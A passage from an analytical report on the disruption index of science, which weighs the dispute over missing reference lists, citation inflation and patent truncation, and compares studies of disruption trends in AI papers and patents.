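The stronger part of their reply is a reanalysis of the original Web of Science data using the regression that Holst and colleagues had proposed, which has an extra variable for empty reference lists. The decline from 1945 to 2010 was 0.082 and highly statistically significant. They also noticed a significant decline in the critics' own results, which the critics had reported in a supplementary table but not discussed.

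Statistical significance means little here, because with more than 22 million papers almost any difference is significant. To show that the decline matters in practice, Park and colleagues compare it with the gap between the average paper, which scores 0.040, and the average Nobel-winning paper, which scores 0.131. The decline is about nine-tenths of that 0.091 gap. But Nobel-winning papers are common at both ends of the index, so their average is a poor measure of excellence. The comparison could equally mean that the index barely separates Nobel-winning work from the rest.

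Park and colleagues also ranked the papers in SciSciNet by score, leaving out those without references, and found that the average rank fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. Over the same period, the average rank for women's share of research teams rose by 13.6 points and the average rank for team size rose by 28. Ranks exaggerate small changes when scores are crowded together near zero. The scores also count all citations to date, not just those from the first five years, so older papers have had more time to displace their references. But four alternative measures with five-year windows also declined, both in SciSciNet and in Web of Science, so the longer window cannot fully explain the decline.

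They also question the quality of the critics' data. The share of works without references is nearly three times as large in SciSciNet as in Web of Science, partly because SciSciNet includes many works that are not research. Title searches found 456 *For Dummies* guides, 26 Dr. Seuss books and five *Captain Underpants* books. Park and colleagues matched 53% of the critics' sample to Web of Science and classified 19.7% of the matched works as non-research. That share fell from 40% in 1945 to 8% in 2010. Editorials and obituaries rarely cite anything, so a shrinking share of them would lower the average disruption score even if the records contained no errors.

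The "one in five" figure describes only the matched half of the sample, and the unmatched half may be better or worse. It also counts conference proceedings, meeting abstracts and book chapters as non-research. Without the whole category of books and proceedings, the figure would be about 13%. Letters and notes count as non-research too, although some of those in the reply's tables have full reference lists, one with 25 entries. Limiting the data to journal articles is a sensible precaution for most sciences, but in machine learning it would remove most of the field's main publications, which appear at conferences.

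SciSciNet's faults also do not affect the 93% result, which comes from the 2023 team's own published scores, with non-research documents excluded.

Park and colleagues found 48 of the 100 checked papers in Web of Science, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. The sample therefore mainly shows that SciSciNet is missing references, and it cannot give the error rate in Web of Science, the database behind the original headline result. But Web of Science also has gaps. Among the papers that Park and colleagues could find in both databases, about a quarter of those without references in Web of Science had some in SciSciNet. Park and colleagues also count references to works that Web of Science does not index. These references cannot enter the disruption score, so a paper that cites only unindexed works would still score 1.

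The dispute over patents is similar. Park and colleagues found that only one of the 100 sampled patents had a reference that met their study's rules. The others cited foreign patents, scientific papers, or US patents that predate the machine-readable records. Leaving these out is standard practice in patent research, not an error, but the formula treats a patent the same way whether its references are missing by mistake or on purpose.

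### Shuffled citations

Both sides also used an experiment in which a program swaps citations between papers at random but keeps each paper's publication year, the number of works it cites and the number of citations it receives. Any trend that remains cannot come from scientists choosing to cite one paper over another.

The 2023 study reported that real papers scored lower than their shuffled counterparts, by a margin that grew over time. Holst and colleagues found that the yearly shuffled averages declined almost exactly as the real ones did. They attribute this to papers with empty reference lists. Shuffling leaves those lists empty, so those papers score 1 in both networks.

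Park and colleagues answer that shuffling also preserves other things, including the number of later papers that cite a paper's references but not the paper itself. They would therefore expect similar trends in the shuffled data, and those trends do not single out empty reference lists as the cause. This is a fair objection to the critics' explanation, but it also implies that the average disruption index can fall just because the volume of citations changes. That problem is broader than missing references and includes citation inflation.

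Park and colleagues used a version of the index that ignores papers that cite only a given paper's references, and found a decline in the real network and a flat line in the shuffled one. The flat line is less informative than it appears, because almost no paper in a large shuffled network cites both a given paper and one of its references. This version therefore scores nearly every paper close to 1 in any year. The decline in the real network is better evidence because it reflects which papers authors chose to cite together.

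### How much of the decline is left

The two sides' estimates are closer than their language suggests. All the figures below come from their regressions, which adjust for factors such as team size and the number of references. For these estimates, Holst and colleagues used papers from SciSciNet, and Park and colleagues used papers from Web of Science.

| Estimate | Adjusts for empty reference lists | Decline for papers, mid-1940s to 2010 | Decline for patents, 1980 to 2010 |
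|---|---|---|---|
| Holst and colleagues | No | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Holst and colleagues | Yes | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Park and colleagues | Yes | 0.082 | 0.155 |
| Park and colleagues, also adjusting for each paper's shuffled score | Yes | 0.044 | 0.068 |

For patents, both sides used the same data and got practically the same answer. They disagree only about whether a decline of 0.16 is large.

For papers, the 0.082 seems too large if 93% of the decline disappears, because the remaining 7% would be only about 0.03 in a field whose average fell by 0.4. The regression gives a larger number partly because it compares each year's scores with the scores the model predicts. Teams grew over the period, and the model associates larger teams with higher scores, so it predicts a rise. The 0.082 therefore includes the shortfall from that predicted rise as well as the fall in the average itself.

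Holst and colleagues showed that empty reference lists produced most of the widely reported decline, at least for papers, and that the published charts hid these lists. Park and colleagues showed that a smaller decline remains after the adjustment, and that SciSciNet is a poor source for judging how many of the empty lists are errors. Checking a random sample of the Web of Science papers that score 1 would be the most direct way to find out how many should have that score, but neither the check of 100 papers nor the reply's matching exercise used such a sample.

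The critics now claim less than they did in 2024. The title of their published paper says that data faults "can partially drive" the decline. VUB, Holst's university, goes further in its press statement, saying that almost the entire decline disappears, though it adds that this does not mean science is becoming more groundbreaking. The remaining decline may still have causes other than a change in science, such as longer reference lists.

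The finding of a stable number of highly disruptive works also needs another look. Park and colleagues say that every analysis in the 2023 study used the complete data, so the count of highly disruptive papers must include the records without references. However, Li and colleagues also found a stable number in a different database, so these records are less likely to explain the whole result.

Outsiders can check little of this. Web of Science does not allow researchers to share its data, so Park and colleagues could not release everything they had used. Holst and colleagues later reconstructed the dataset, and Funk told The Economist that they had done so improperly. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) does not take a side and blames the closed data and a journal process that took three years to publish the critique. In late October, *Meta Morsels 3* (Curry, 2026) described the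 dispute as "not yet fully resolved" but noted signs of a possible compromise.

### The inventory of 105 studies

Park and colleagues also argue that the evidence for a decline no longer depends on their own 2023 study. According to INSEAD's statement, more than 100 independent studies found the same thing. That figure comes from the inventory by Wu and colleagues, whose five authors include all three who wrote the 2023 study. They collected 1,587 publications that cite any of four well-known papers on disruption (one is the 2023 study), added some by hand, and kept the 105 with original evidence on trends over time. Most of these report a decline.

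The 105 entries are not fully independent. One is the reply to Holst and colleagues, and two others, both by Li and colleagues, use the same 41 million papers. Many of the rest draw on a few large databases, so they could share the same missing references. Wu and colleagues summarise what each study reported without grading its methods, although they sometimes add comments. For example, they object that one study, which found no clear trend after adjustments, uses data that begin only in 1995 and exclude papers with few references.

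The entries that use no citations are more useful here, because missing references cannot affect them. One group analysed the text of US patents and found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others measured how often new firms displace established ones, or how much new car models differ from older ones, and also found declines. These results make it harder to dismiss the whole idea as a database error. But measuring how much car models change is very different from measuring whether scientific papers displace their sources, and the agreement between these measures may be partly a coincidence.

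The inventory also lists exceptions. Disruption rose in fetal surgery, highly disruptive patents recovered after 2008, especially in information technology, and economics papers related to machine learning became more disruptive after 2010. One study of AI research found an increase after 2014, although a study of AI patents found a decline. Wu and colleagues argue that a purely mechanical fault would not make disruption rise mostly in young or fast-changing fields. The argument has some force, but fields also differ in how quickly their records improved and their reference lists grew, which could produce exceptions too.

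## Longer reference lists and missing old patents

Even with complete records, a paper's disruption index would depend on how many works it cites, and scientists cite more works than they used to. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020, according to *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025). Across Web of Science, the number of papers has grown by about 3.3% a year and the average reference list by 1.8%, so the total number of citations doubles every 13.6 years.

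### Why longer lists push scores towards zero

An invented example separates the effect of longer reference lists from any change in how authors choose references. Suppose 10,000 papers appear during a new paper's citation window, and their authors pick references at random from 10,000 earlier works, including the new paper and everything it cites. Every work is equally likely to be cited, so no paper displaces any other. The table gives the average counts for the new paper.

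| | Every paper lists 10 works | Later papers list 40, the new paper lists 10 | Every paper lists 40 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to the new paper | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| n_f (cite only the new paper) | 9.9 | 38.4 | 34.1 |
| n_b (cite it and a reference) | 0.1 | 1.6 | 5.9 |
| n_r (cite only a reference) | 99 | 391 | 1,475 |
| Disruption index | 0.090 | 0.085 | 0.019 |

When every reference list grows from 10 works to 40, the score falls by almost four-fifths, even though authors still choose their references at random. Later authors have more of a paper's references to cite alongside it, so n_b rises from 1% to 15% of the citing papers. n_r grows fifteenfold, while citations to the paper itself grow only fourfold.

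The middle column shows that nearly all of the fall comes from the new paper's own reference list. If only the later papers cite more, the new paper and its references both gain citations, and the gains largely cancel. Comparing papers with equally long reference lists should therefore remove most of the bias. But real authors cite related works together, so n_b is larger than in the example, and matching on list length may work less well.

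Petersen and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a more general argument. They reason that n_r grows with the number of papers multiplied by the average list length, while n_f + n_b grows only with the number of papers. The ratio of n_r to n_f + n_b is therefore proportional to list length, and because this ratio is in the denominator of the index, longer lists push the score towards zero. The number of papers cancels out, so by this argument a field could publish ten times as much without lowering its average score if its lists stayed the same length.

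One of their illustrations is less convincing. They compare two papers that differ only in how often later authors cite one of their references, using a typical 1980s rate for one paper and a typical 2000s rate for the other. The scores are 0.69 and 0.45. The formula gives these scores when n_f = 10, n_b = 1, and n_r is 2 for the first paper and 9 for the second. A median paper also received 2 citations within five years in the first period and 9 in the second. But citation inflation would have raised the new paper's own citations too. If all three counts had grown in the same proportion, the score would have stayed at 0.69.

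Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) tried to correct for longer lists by subtracting the number of a paper's references from n_r. In the last column of the table, this would change n_r from 1,475 to 1,435 and the score from 0.0186 to 0.0191, which is too small a change to correct for the longer lists.

### Artificial networks and a natural comparison

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in the preprint of *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, tested whether longer reference lists could lower the disruption index without any change in science. They grew artificial citation networks over 150 simulated years, starting with 30 papers that had five references each. In one set of ten networks, the lists grew at the real-world rate throughout and reached 73 references. In the other set, they stayed at 34 references from year 108 onwards.

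Up to that point, the average score fell by about as much as the 2023 study had reported for real papers. It then kept falling in the networks where lists kept growing and began to rise in the others. Longer lists can therefore produce a decline of the reported size, at least in a model where all papers from the same year have equally long lists, but this does not show that they caused the decline in real papers. Wu and colleagues raise a similar objection to a companion study by the same team, whose simulation was not compared with real trends.

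Petersen and colleagues also looked for a case in which real papers differed in little except length. In 2011 the journal *PNAS* introduced a longer, online-only format called PNAS Plus. Of the 18,644 articles that the journal published from 2011 to 2015, 12.6% used this format. PNAS Plus articles had an average of 57 references, compared with 41 for ordinary articles, but the two groups had similar team sizes and citation counts.

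The PNAS Plus articles scored slightly closer to zero, and the difference in list length accounted for the whole gap. Based on the study's coefficient, doubling a paper's references moves its score only about 0.003 closer to zero, but that is roughly 0.4 of a standard deviation because scores in this sample vary so little. Petersen and colleagues give 0.6 of a standard deviation, which corresponds to somewhat more than a doubling. Authors chose the format, so the longer articles may have differed in other ways, such as reporting more experiments. The test also used the absolute value of the score, so it cannot show whether a paper has become more consolidating.

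### Real papers from 1995 to 2015

For their main reanalysis, Petersen and colleagues used 7.8 million journal articles from SciSciNet, published between 1995 and 2015. They kept only articles with 10 to 200 references, 1 to 25 authors and 1 to 1,000 citations in the first five years, all from the 1,000 journals with the most such articles. The minimum of ten references excludes records with empty reference lists and most editorials and book reviews.

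After they adjusted for reference list length, team size and citations, the average score rose by only about 0.0005 over the 21 years, or 6% of a standard deviation, which they call noise.

Wu and colleagues, three of whom wrote the 2023 study, have two objections. The first is that the steepest decline, between 1945 and 1990, was over before the sample begins. This is a fair point about science as a whole, but missing reference lists also distort the scores most in the early decades. The later period matters more for AI anyway, because most AI papers are recent.

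They also object that the filters may remove disruptive work. Watson and Crick's paper on DNA had six references and Turing's paper on computable numbers had seven, so the minimum of ten would have excluded both. The upper limit on citations removes very few papers, but in AI these would include some of the most influential ones. Restricting the sample to journals also leaves out most machine learning research.

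The two sides also disagree about whether the regression in the 2023 study included the length of each paper's reference list. Petersen and colleagues say it did not, while Park and colleagues include that length among the variables they say they kept unchanged from that regression. In Park and colleagues' model, each additional reference lowers the score by 0.0006. Petersen and colleagues argue that the relationship is not linear, so they use the logarithm of list length and its square.

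Whether to adjust for list length depends on why lists have grown. If authors cite more because databases make it easier, or because more co-authors want their own work mentioned, the adjustment removes an error. If they cite more because each paper rests on more earlier work, longer lists are a sign of consolidation, and the adjustment removes part of the real trend. Adjusting for citations raises the same problem, since the citation count, n_f + n_b, is part of the formula. None of these studies separates the two explanations, and both are probably partly true.

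### A weighted index

R. Alexander Bentley and colleagues (2023) weighted the index to account for the number of papers published each year and the number of citations those papers make. According to Petersen and colleagues, the weighted score rose from the early 1990s to 2013. Wu and colleagues describe the same study, which covers the life sciences from 1930 to 2015, as showing a steep decline between 1930 and 1950, scores near zero for the 50 years after about 1970, and modest growth since 2000. Both summaries include a recent rise in scores, but they give different dates for when it began.

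Corrections of this type can also remove real changes in disruption. Wu and colleagues list a study of physics papers that rescaled the index so that every year had a comparable distribution of scores. The result was flat, but the rescaling would have removed any trend over time.

Evidence also suggests that citation inflation does not explain the whole decline. Yu, Rahwan and Jia (2025) analysed 114 million papers from several databases and still found a decline after checking for citation inflation and for papers without references, according to the inventory by Wu and colleagues. The study's data run from 1950 to 2024, so they cover most of the period of steep decline, unlike the data Petersen and colleagues used.

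### The likely bias in AI papers

Petersen and colleagues report list lengths for *Nature* and *PNAS* but not for machine learning conferences, so their work shows the direction of the bias in AI but not its size. If AI authors have lengthened their reference lists as other scientists have, the average disruption index, which is usually slightly positive, will have fallen towards zero. A measured fall in AI disruption may therefore be partly an artefact of longer lists, while a measured rise would be harder to dismiss because it would have occurred despite the bias.

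Some researchers report the share of papers that score above zero instead of the average score. This avoids the effect of n_r, which changes the size of a score but never its sign, but it doesn't avoid the effect of n_b. A paper with a longer reference list is more likely to share a reference with the papers that cite it, especially in machine learning, where many authors cite the same optimisers and datasets. The share above zero can therefore fall as lists grow, even if later authors use new papers in the same way as before.

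### Patents that lost their oldest references

The US patent office has kept patents in machine-readable form only since 1976, and the 2023 study left out all references to patents from before that year. *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* by Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023) gives the example of a patent issued in 1980 that cites 13 patents, all from between 1958 and 1974. With those left out, it has no references, so it gets the maximum score if anyone cites it. A patent issued in 2003 keeps all 11 of its references because they are to patents from 1987 or later.

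Truncation means leaving out references to work from before a cutoff date. It affects the earliest patents most, because most of what they cite is older than the cutoff, and the effect fades over time. The average disruption score therefore starts far too high and falls quickly towards its true value, which looks like a real decline.

Macher and colleagues restored the missing references and recalculated the index for 3.66 million patents.

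| Average disruption index | 1980 | 2010 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| References before 1976 left out | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| All references to US patents included | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Truncation accounts for 0.30 of the 0.34 fall in the average score of patents between 1980 and 2010, or 88%. This percentage applies only to patents, not to scientific papers. The remaining fall, from 0.09 to 0.05, is not necessarily trivial. Macher and colleagues call it marginal because it covers only 2% of the range from −1 to 1, but almost all scores lie close to zero, and the fall is a loss of more than two-fifths.

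They also moved the cutoff to 1986 and then to 1996. Each time, the average started high, fell steeply for several years and then joined the curve based on complete references. A real decline in invention would not start again each time the cutoff moved later.

Truncation also changes which patents count as disruptive. Of the 1980 patents that scored above 0.75 without their old references, only 15% still did with complete lists, and 25% were consolidating.

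This probably explains why the regressions by Park and colleagues and by Holst and colleagues still found a fall of about 0.16 for patents after adjusting for empty reference lists. The adjustment applies only to patents that lost every reference, so a patent that lost ten of its 13 references can still have a score that is much too high. The regressions also adjust for team size and other factors, so their result is not strictly comparable with the 0.04 that Macher and colleagues found.

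Park and colleagues defend counting only citations to granted US patents, partly because records of foreign patents and of applications are often incomplete. That is a reasonable argument for leaving out foreign patents but a weak one for leaving out old American ones, because calculating the index doesn't require the old patent's text or date. It requires only the patent's number, which is printed in the reference list of the patent that cites it.

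### Citations to applications

A 1999 law created another gap in the data, this one affecting recent patents. It required the patent office to publish applications 18 months after filing, and later patents began to cite applications as well as granted patents. By 2015, citations to applications made up a quarter of all citations in US patents. Leaving them out shortens the recorded reference lists, which raises the patents' scores.

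Macher and colleagues extended the data to 2016 to measure this effect. When they restored references before 1976 but still left out applications, the average fell until about 2005, then rose, and was almost back at its 1980 level by 2016. When they also included applications, the average fell slightly until 2005 and then stayed about level.

The two corrections also change the trend in the number of highly disruptive patents, which the 2023 study had described as stable. Using that study's method, Macher and colleagues found that the number of patents scoring above 0.75 fell by more than half between 1980 and 2010. With both corrections, the number more than doubled between 1980 and 2016, with most of the growth after 2008. Wu and colleagues describe the rebound as strongest in information technology.

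The number of highly disruptive patents rose, but their share may not have. The data contain about 277,000 patents a year for 2011 to 2016, up from an average of 118,000 a year for 1980 to 2010. If the number of highly disruptive patents only somewhat more than doubled, their share probably did not rise.

The 1999 law may also have changed what companies patent. Wu and colleagues list a study by Boot and Vladimirov (2025) that used the law as a natural experiment and found that the proportion of non-disruptive patents rose substantially, possibly because companies prefer to keep their most valuable inventions secret if an application would soon reveal them. If so, part of the decline in patents' disruptiveness would come from companies disclosing fewer of these inventions.

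### Disruption in AI patents

Cao and Cai (2026), in *Decreasing disruption and increasing concentration of artificial intelligence*, studied US AI patents from 1976 to 2020. They found "a noticeable decline over the past two decades" in nearly all branches of AI, according to the inventory by Wu and colleagues. The inventory lists the patent office as their data source but doesn't specify whether they included references to patents before 1976 or to applications, so it is unclear whether the same truncation affects their results.

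Truncation is unlikely to have caused the decline, which took place mainly after 2000. If Cao and Cai left out the old references, their scores for the late 1970s and the 1980s are too high, and any steep fall in those years is suspect. But Macher and colleagues found that the truncated and complete averages were nearly the same by 2000. They also found that truncation matters least in information technology, where patents mostly cite recent work.

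Leaving out citations to applications would have the opposite effect, because it raises the scores of recent patents. If Cao and Cai left them out, the true decline is probably steeper than they report.

Longer reference lists are a more plausible source of error. The average number of references in US AI patents peaked around 2014 and has since fallen, according to PatentWorld's *The growth of AI-related patenting activity in the United States*. Growing lists could have lowered AI patents' scores until about 2014, but shrinking lists should have raised them afterwards. The fall in references may be partly an artefact if PatentWorld counts only citations to granted patents.

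The scores for the last few years may rest on fewer years of citations than earlier scores, because a patent granted in 2020 completes a five-year citation window only in 2025. Researchers also use very different methods to decide which patents count as AI, so a decline in one set of patents may not appear in another.

Cao and Cai found that AI patents have become less disruptive, while the rebound in information technology is a rise in the number of highly disruptive patents across a much broader field. Both could be true if companies file more groundbreaking AI patents than before but the number of routine ones has grown much more.

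## Disruption scores of AI papers from 1950 to 2024

The dispute about science as a whole mostly concerns papers from before 2010. For AI the later years matter more, because they include the rise of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Studies that apply the disruption index to AI papers disagree about those years. Two report a rise that began between 2010 and 2014, a third reports a decline, and a fourth finds that researchers become less disruptive after they move from universities to companies. Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' use of different papers, databases and versions of the index.

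### A fall until 2014, then a rise

*Will Affiliation Diversity Promote the Disruptiveness of Papers in Artificial Intelligence?* (Tang, Li and Yi, 2024) has the longest series, covering 646,100 AI papers from 1950 to 2019. The papers come from Microsoft Academic Graph, a publication database that Microsoft stopped updating at the end of 2021. According to the inventory by Wu and colleagues, the papers' average disruption percentile fell steadily until 2014, then rose sharply as deep learning spread.

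A paper's percentile is its rank within a comparison group, so it depends on which papers are in the group. If Tang and colleagues had ranked each paper only against AI papers from the same year, the average would be about 50 every year, so their group must be wider. It might contain AI papers from all years, in which case the rise means that AI papers became more disruptive. Or it might contain papers from every field in the same year, in which case AI papers could have risen in rank while becoming less disruptive, because other papers declined faster.

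The rise is also less well documented than the fall. Wu and colleagues quote the phrase "startling upward trends" to describe disruptiveness, but replace the subject of the quoted sentence with "[it]". The abstract by Tang and colleagues uses the phrase for the diversity of authors' affiliations and does not mention a rise in disruptiveness. The phrase may appear twice in Tang and colleagues' paper, or the inventory may apply it to the wrong trend.

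Missing reference lists may have produced part of the fall, as they did in the data that Holst and colleagues tested. Those data came partly from SciSciNet, a database built largely from Microsoft Academic Graph. Percentiles reduce this error but don't remove it, because a record without references still gets a rank near 100. If such records dropped from 10% of papers to 1% while all other papers kept an average rank of 50, the overall average would fall from about 55 to 50.5.

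A separate 2024 study in the *Journal of Informetrics* also points to a decline, without relying on citations. Wu and colleagues include it in their inventory, and its first author is also named Tang. It estimates disruptiveness from the text of 665,000 papers by AI researchers from 1961 to 2023. Papers became less disruptive over time, and researchers who had started their careers earlier tended to be more disruptive. The inventory's summary of the study includes no mention of a recovery after 2014. Missing references cannot affect this result, but a text measure may capture novelty more than displacement.

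### A sharp rise at AI conferences after 2010

Liang and colleagues studied papers published between 1995 and 2020 at about 50 conferences listed on a website that tracks submission deadlines. The list includes NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, as well as conferences on computer vision, language processing, robotics and data mining. Their citation data come from a late 2021 copy of Microsoft Academic Graph. They report a "dramatic increase in disruptiveness" after 2010 for papers from universities, companies and mixed teams.

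Citation inflation should have pushed these scores towards zero, so it is unlikely to have caused the rise, but other errors could have. Liang and colleagues do not mention excluding records with empty reference lists, which can raise scores. AI researchers also increasingly cite preprints. If a database stores the preprint and conference versions of a paper as two works, the paper being scored may cite one version while a later paper cites the scored paper and the other version. The program then counts the later paper in n_f instead of n_b, which raises the score.

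Liang and colleagues also do not state the citation window for their disruption index, though they counted citations over five years to measure a paper's impact. With a five-year window, only papers published up to 2016 would have complete scores. If they instead used every citation up to 2021, a paper from 2000 would have 21 years of citations counted and a paper from 2019 only two. Zhou and colleagues found that most papers score higher after ten years than after five, so using every citation would probably have lowered recent scores and made the rise look smaller than it was. In either case, the scores for 2017 to 2020 are provisional.

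### Industry papers score higher, academic papers are more novel

Liang and colleagues also compared papers whose authors all worked at companies with papers whose authors all worked at universities. The industry papers' average disruption index was 42% higher. In 2020, the median atypicality, a measure of novelty, was 2.8 times as high for academic papers as for industry papers.

The 42% gap is a percentage of a small number. Average disruption scores usually lie close to zero, and averages of 0.010 and 0.014 would give a 40% gap, just as 0.10 and 0.14 would. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper indicates, because it reports a p-value below 0.001 for a t-statistic of 2.75, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006. The gap is probably real, but it is unadjusted. The paper's regressions adjust citation counts and novelty for subfield, team size, seniority and year, but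 don't include disruption scores. The academic advantage in novelty remained after these adjustments.

The two results are compatible because a paper's own authors determine its novelty, while later authors determine its disruption score through their citations. One of the most atypical papers, according to Liang and colleagues, combined Bayesian statistics with neural networks to read chest X-rays from uncertain labels. Radiologists and statisticians still had no reason to stop citing the work it drew on. By contrast, a company that publishes a better general-purpose network design gives everyone who used the old design a reason to switch. In 2022, companies produced 25 of the state-of-the-art language and vision models in the study's data, and universities produced two.

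Part of the gap may be arithmetic. Suppose that 100 later papers cite an academic paper, and 60 of them cite none of its references. Another 150 cite an industry paper, and 90 of them cite none of its references. The proportion is 60% in both cases. If 900 further papers cite only the references of each, the scores are:

- Academic paper: (60 − 40) / (60 + 40 + 900) = 0.020
- Industry paper: (90 − 60) / (90 + 60 + 900) = 0.029

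The industry paper scores 43% higher only because more people cite it. Papers by company teams from 2015 were 74% more likely than those by academic teams to be in the top 10% of AI papers by citations. Dropping n_r from the formula would remove the effect of these extra citations on the score, but Liang and colleagues did not report such a test.

Among the mixed teams, they found that those whose first and last authors both worked at companies had the most disruptive papers. Teams with academics in both positions had relatively low disruption scores but more novel papers. In AI papers, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author usually leads the group, so collaboration itself seems to matter less than who is in charge. Tang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about collaboration by pairing papers from diverse institutions with otherwise comparable papers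 from similar ones. The diverse teams' papers were only 1.75% less disruptive.

AI papers with high disruption scores also seem to have more practical use. Wang Xianwen and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 680,000 AI papers in *科学论文的颠覆性与其技术影响的关系* ("The relationship between the disruptiveness of scientific papers and their technological impact"). Patents were more likely to cite the disruptive papers, and cited them sooner. Highly cited papers also tend to attract patent citations, so this does not prove that displacing earlier work made the disruptive papers useful.

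### What happens when researchers move to companies

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki et al., 2025) followed about 143,000 researchers through 1.7 million papers in OpenAlex from 2000 to 2021. Moves from universities to industry became more common. After researchers moved, their papers became less disruptive, less novel and less cited, and these declines were larger the longer the researchers stayed in industry.

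Both this result and the finding that industry papers are more disruptive can be true, because the two studies make different comparisons. Liang and colleagues compared papers by different people, while Jurowetzki and colleagues compared the same people before and after a move to industry. Suppose that academics score 0.010 on average, but companies hire the ones who score 0.020, and these researchers' average falls to 0.014 after they move. Industry papers would then score 40% higher than academic papers, even though the people who wrote them had become less disruptive.

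The hiring pattern makes this plausible, since young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move, especially to large technology companies. But the drop may also occur because companies recruit people just after a major success, when their next papers would usually be less remarkable even if they stayed. The right comparison would be with equally successful researchers who remained at a university. Companies also keep some of their work secret, so a researcher's published papers may not accurately reflect what they do after the move.

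The result concerns researchers' careers, so it cannot show whether AI papers in general have become more or less disruptive. A steady flow of researchers into industry would lower the field's average if moving makes their work less disruptive, but not if their scores would have fallen anyway.

### Four journals and four citation windows

The evidence for a recent decline comes from a master's thesis, *Disruption in Marketing academia* (Van Zutphen, 2023), which mainly studied marketing journals and used AI as a benchmark. Its AI sample contains 10,148 Web of Science articles published from 1975 to 2019 in four journals: *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, the *International Journal of Computer Vision*, *Artificial Intelligence* and *Artificial Intelligence Review*.

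The thesis uses a version of the index that leaves out n_r and counts a later paper in n_b only if it cites at least five of the new paper's references. Van Zutphen calculated it over three-, five- and ten-year citation windows, and with all citations up to 2022. A paper needed at least ten references and at least ten citations within the window to qualify, and 3,884 AI papers did so with the five-year window.

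AI papers scored higher than marketing papers with every window, but their scores appeared to decline in the most recent years while those of marketing papers recovered. Van Zutphen then ran a regression that adjusted for the number of references, the number of authors, article length and the number of references missing from the database. The table shows the regression's yearly estimates of how the AI average changed.

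| Citation window | 2000 to 2010, unadjusted | 2000 to 2010, adjusted | 2010 to 2017, unadjusted | 2010 to 2017, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | −0.30 | −0.35 | −0.08 | +0.15 |
| Five years | −0.11 | −0.21 | −0.17 | +0.07 |
| All citations to 2022 | −0.21 | −0.28 | −0.32 | −0.15 |

Scores fell between 2000 and 2010 in every version. After 2010, the adjusted scores rose slightly with the two fixed windows and fell when all citations were counted. The all-citations version, in the last row, is the least reliable for comparing years, because a paper from 2000 had 22 years to collect citations and a paper from 2017 had five. The rises are small and could be chance, because only 200 to 300 papers a year qualified for the five-year window. Van Zutphen reasonably calls the trend in the final years "somewhat inconclusive", so the thesis is weak evidence for a continuing decline.

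In the regression with the five-year window, each missing reference raised an AI paper's score by about 0.03, so a paper missing ten would score about 0.3 too high. Van Zutphen matched papers by DOI, a permanent identifier for articles. Many machine learning conference papers have no DOI, so the records probably lack some of the most important references in recent AI research.

The citation requirement may also have changed which papers the average covers. About 33% of the AI papers from 2000 met the conditions for the five-year window, compared with 55% of those from 2010 and 73% of those from 2017. The average therefore covers a select group of the early papers but most of the later ones. If well-cited papers are more likely to replace earlier work, this broader coverage alone would lower the average.

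### The conference study and the journal study compared

Liang et al. and van Zutphen give opposite accounts of the years after 2010, and both describe their methods in enough detail to compare them closely.

| | Liang and colleagues | Van Zutphen |
|---|---|---|
| Where the papers appeared | About 50 conferences | Four journals |
| Years | 1995 to 2020 | 1975 to 2019 |
| Number of papers | About 205,000 in the novelty analysis | 10,148, of which 3,884 qualified for the five-year window |
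| Database | Microsoft Academic Graph | Web of Science |
| Version of the index | Standard | Without n_r, with a threshold of five references |
| Citation window | Not stated | Three, five and ten years, and all citations to 2022 |
| Adjustment for longer reference lists | None | Regression |
| Trend after 2010 | Sharp rise | Unadjusted scores fell; adjusted scores rose slightly with fixed windows |

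The choice of papers is probably the most important difference. Liang and colleagues name ResNet (an image-recognition network from Microsoft), the Transformer and BERT as examples of industry breakthroughs, and all three appeared at conferences, not in the journals the thesis covers. Two of the thesis's four journals supplied 68% of its papers and deal mainly with computer vision and pattern recognition, so language processing is almost absent. AI journals also often publish longer versions of conference papers. The longer version usually cites the first, and a later paper that cites both adds to the first version's influence but makes the longer one look consolidating.

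The journals therefore record a slower and more cumulative part of AI research, and a decline there is compatible with a rise at conferences.

The results also depend on the version of the index. Citations to deep learning papers grew very quickly after 2012, while much of the work they built on received less attention. The standard index is affected by both changes, but van Zutphen's version omits n_r and so misses the second. Some of the sharp rise at conferences could therefore come from the popularity of new papers rather than a change in how later authors treat older ones.

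Liang and colleagues used a much more representative sample of AI papers, but van Zutphen measured disruption more carefully. Once van Zutphen adjusts for reference lists, disruption scores over fixed windows no longer decline after 2010, which brings the two studies' results closer. Together they give little support to the idea that AI papers kept becoming less disruptive through the 2010s, and they do not establish how large any increase was.

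### Newcomers who cite only recent work

A rise in scores after 2010 could also come from newcomers to the field. Suppose a 2012 deep learning paper builds on neural network research from the 1990s, and 500 papers cite only the older research. Among papers by established researchers, 50 cite the 2012 paper but not the older research and 50 cite both, so the score is zero. Then newcomers, who learned the subject from recent papers and online courses, write 200 papers that cite the 2012 paper, and only 20 of these also cite the older research. The score becomes (230 − 70) / (230 + 70 + 500) = 0.20, although established researchers treat the 2012 paper as they did before.

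Newcomers may stop citing older methods because they no longer need them, in which case the disruption index correctly records a change. But they may also still use an old idea without knowing where it came from. Backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates how to adjust a network's parameters during training, became well known through work in the 1980s. Nearly everyone who trains a neural network still uses it, but few cite its source.

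Evidence from other fields fits this pattern. A 2022 study by Singh and colleagues of 1.5 million preprints in 175 fields, included in the inventory by Wu and colleagues, found that disruption was highest when a field was new and declined as it matured. Deep learning was close to a new field in 2012, with new methods, software and people, so a temporary rise in disruption would be normal. Scores should then have started to fall as the field settled, but the data from Tang and colleagues and Liang and colleagues end in 2019 and 2020.

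### Papers from 2020 to 2024

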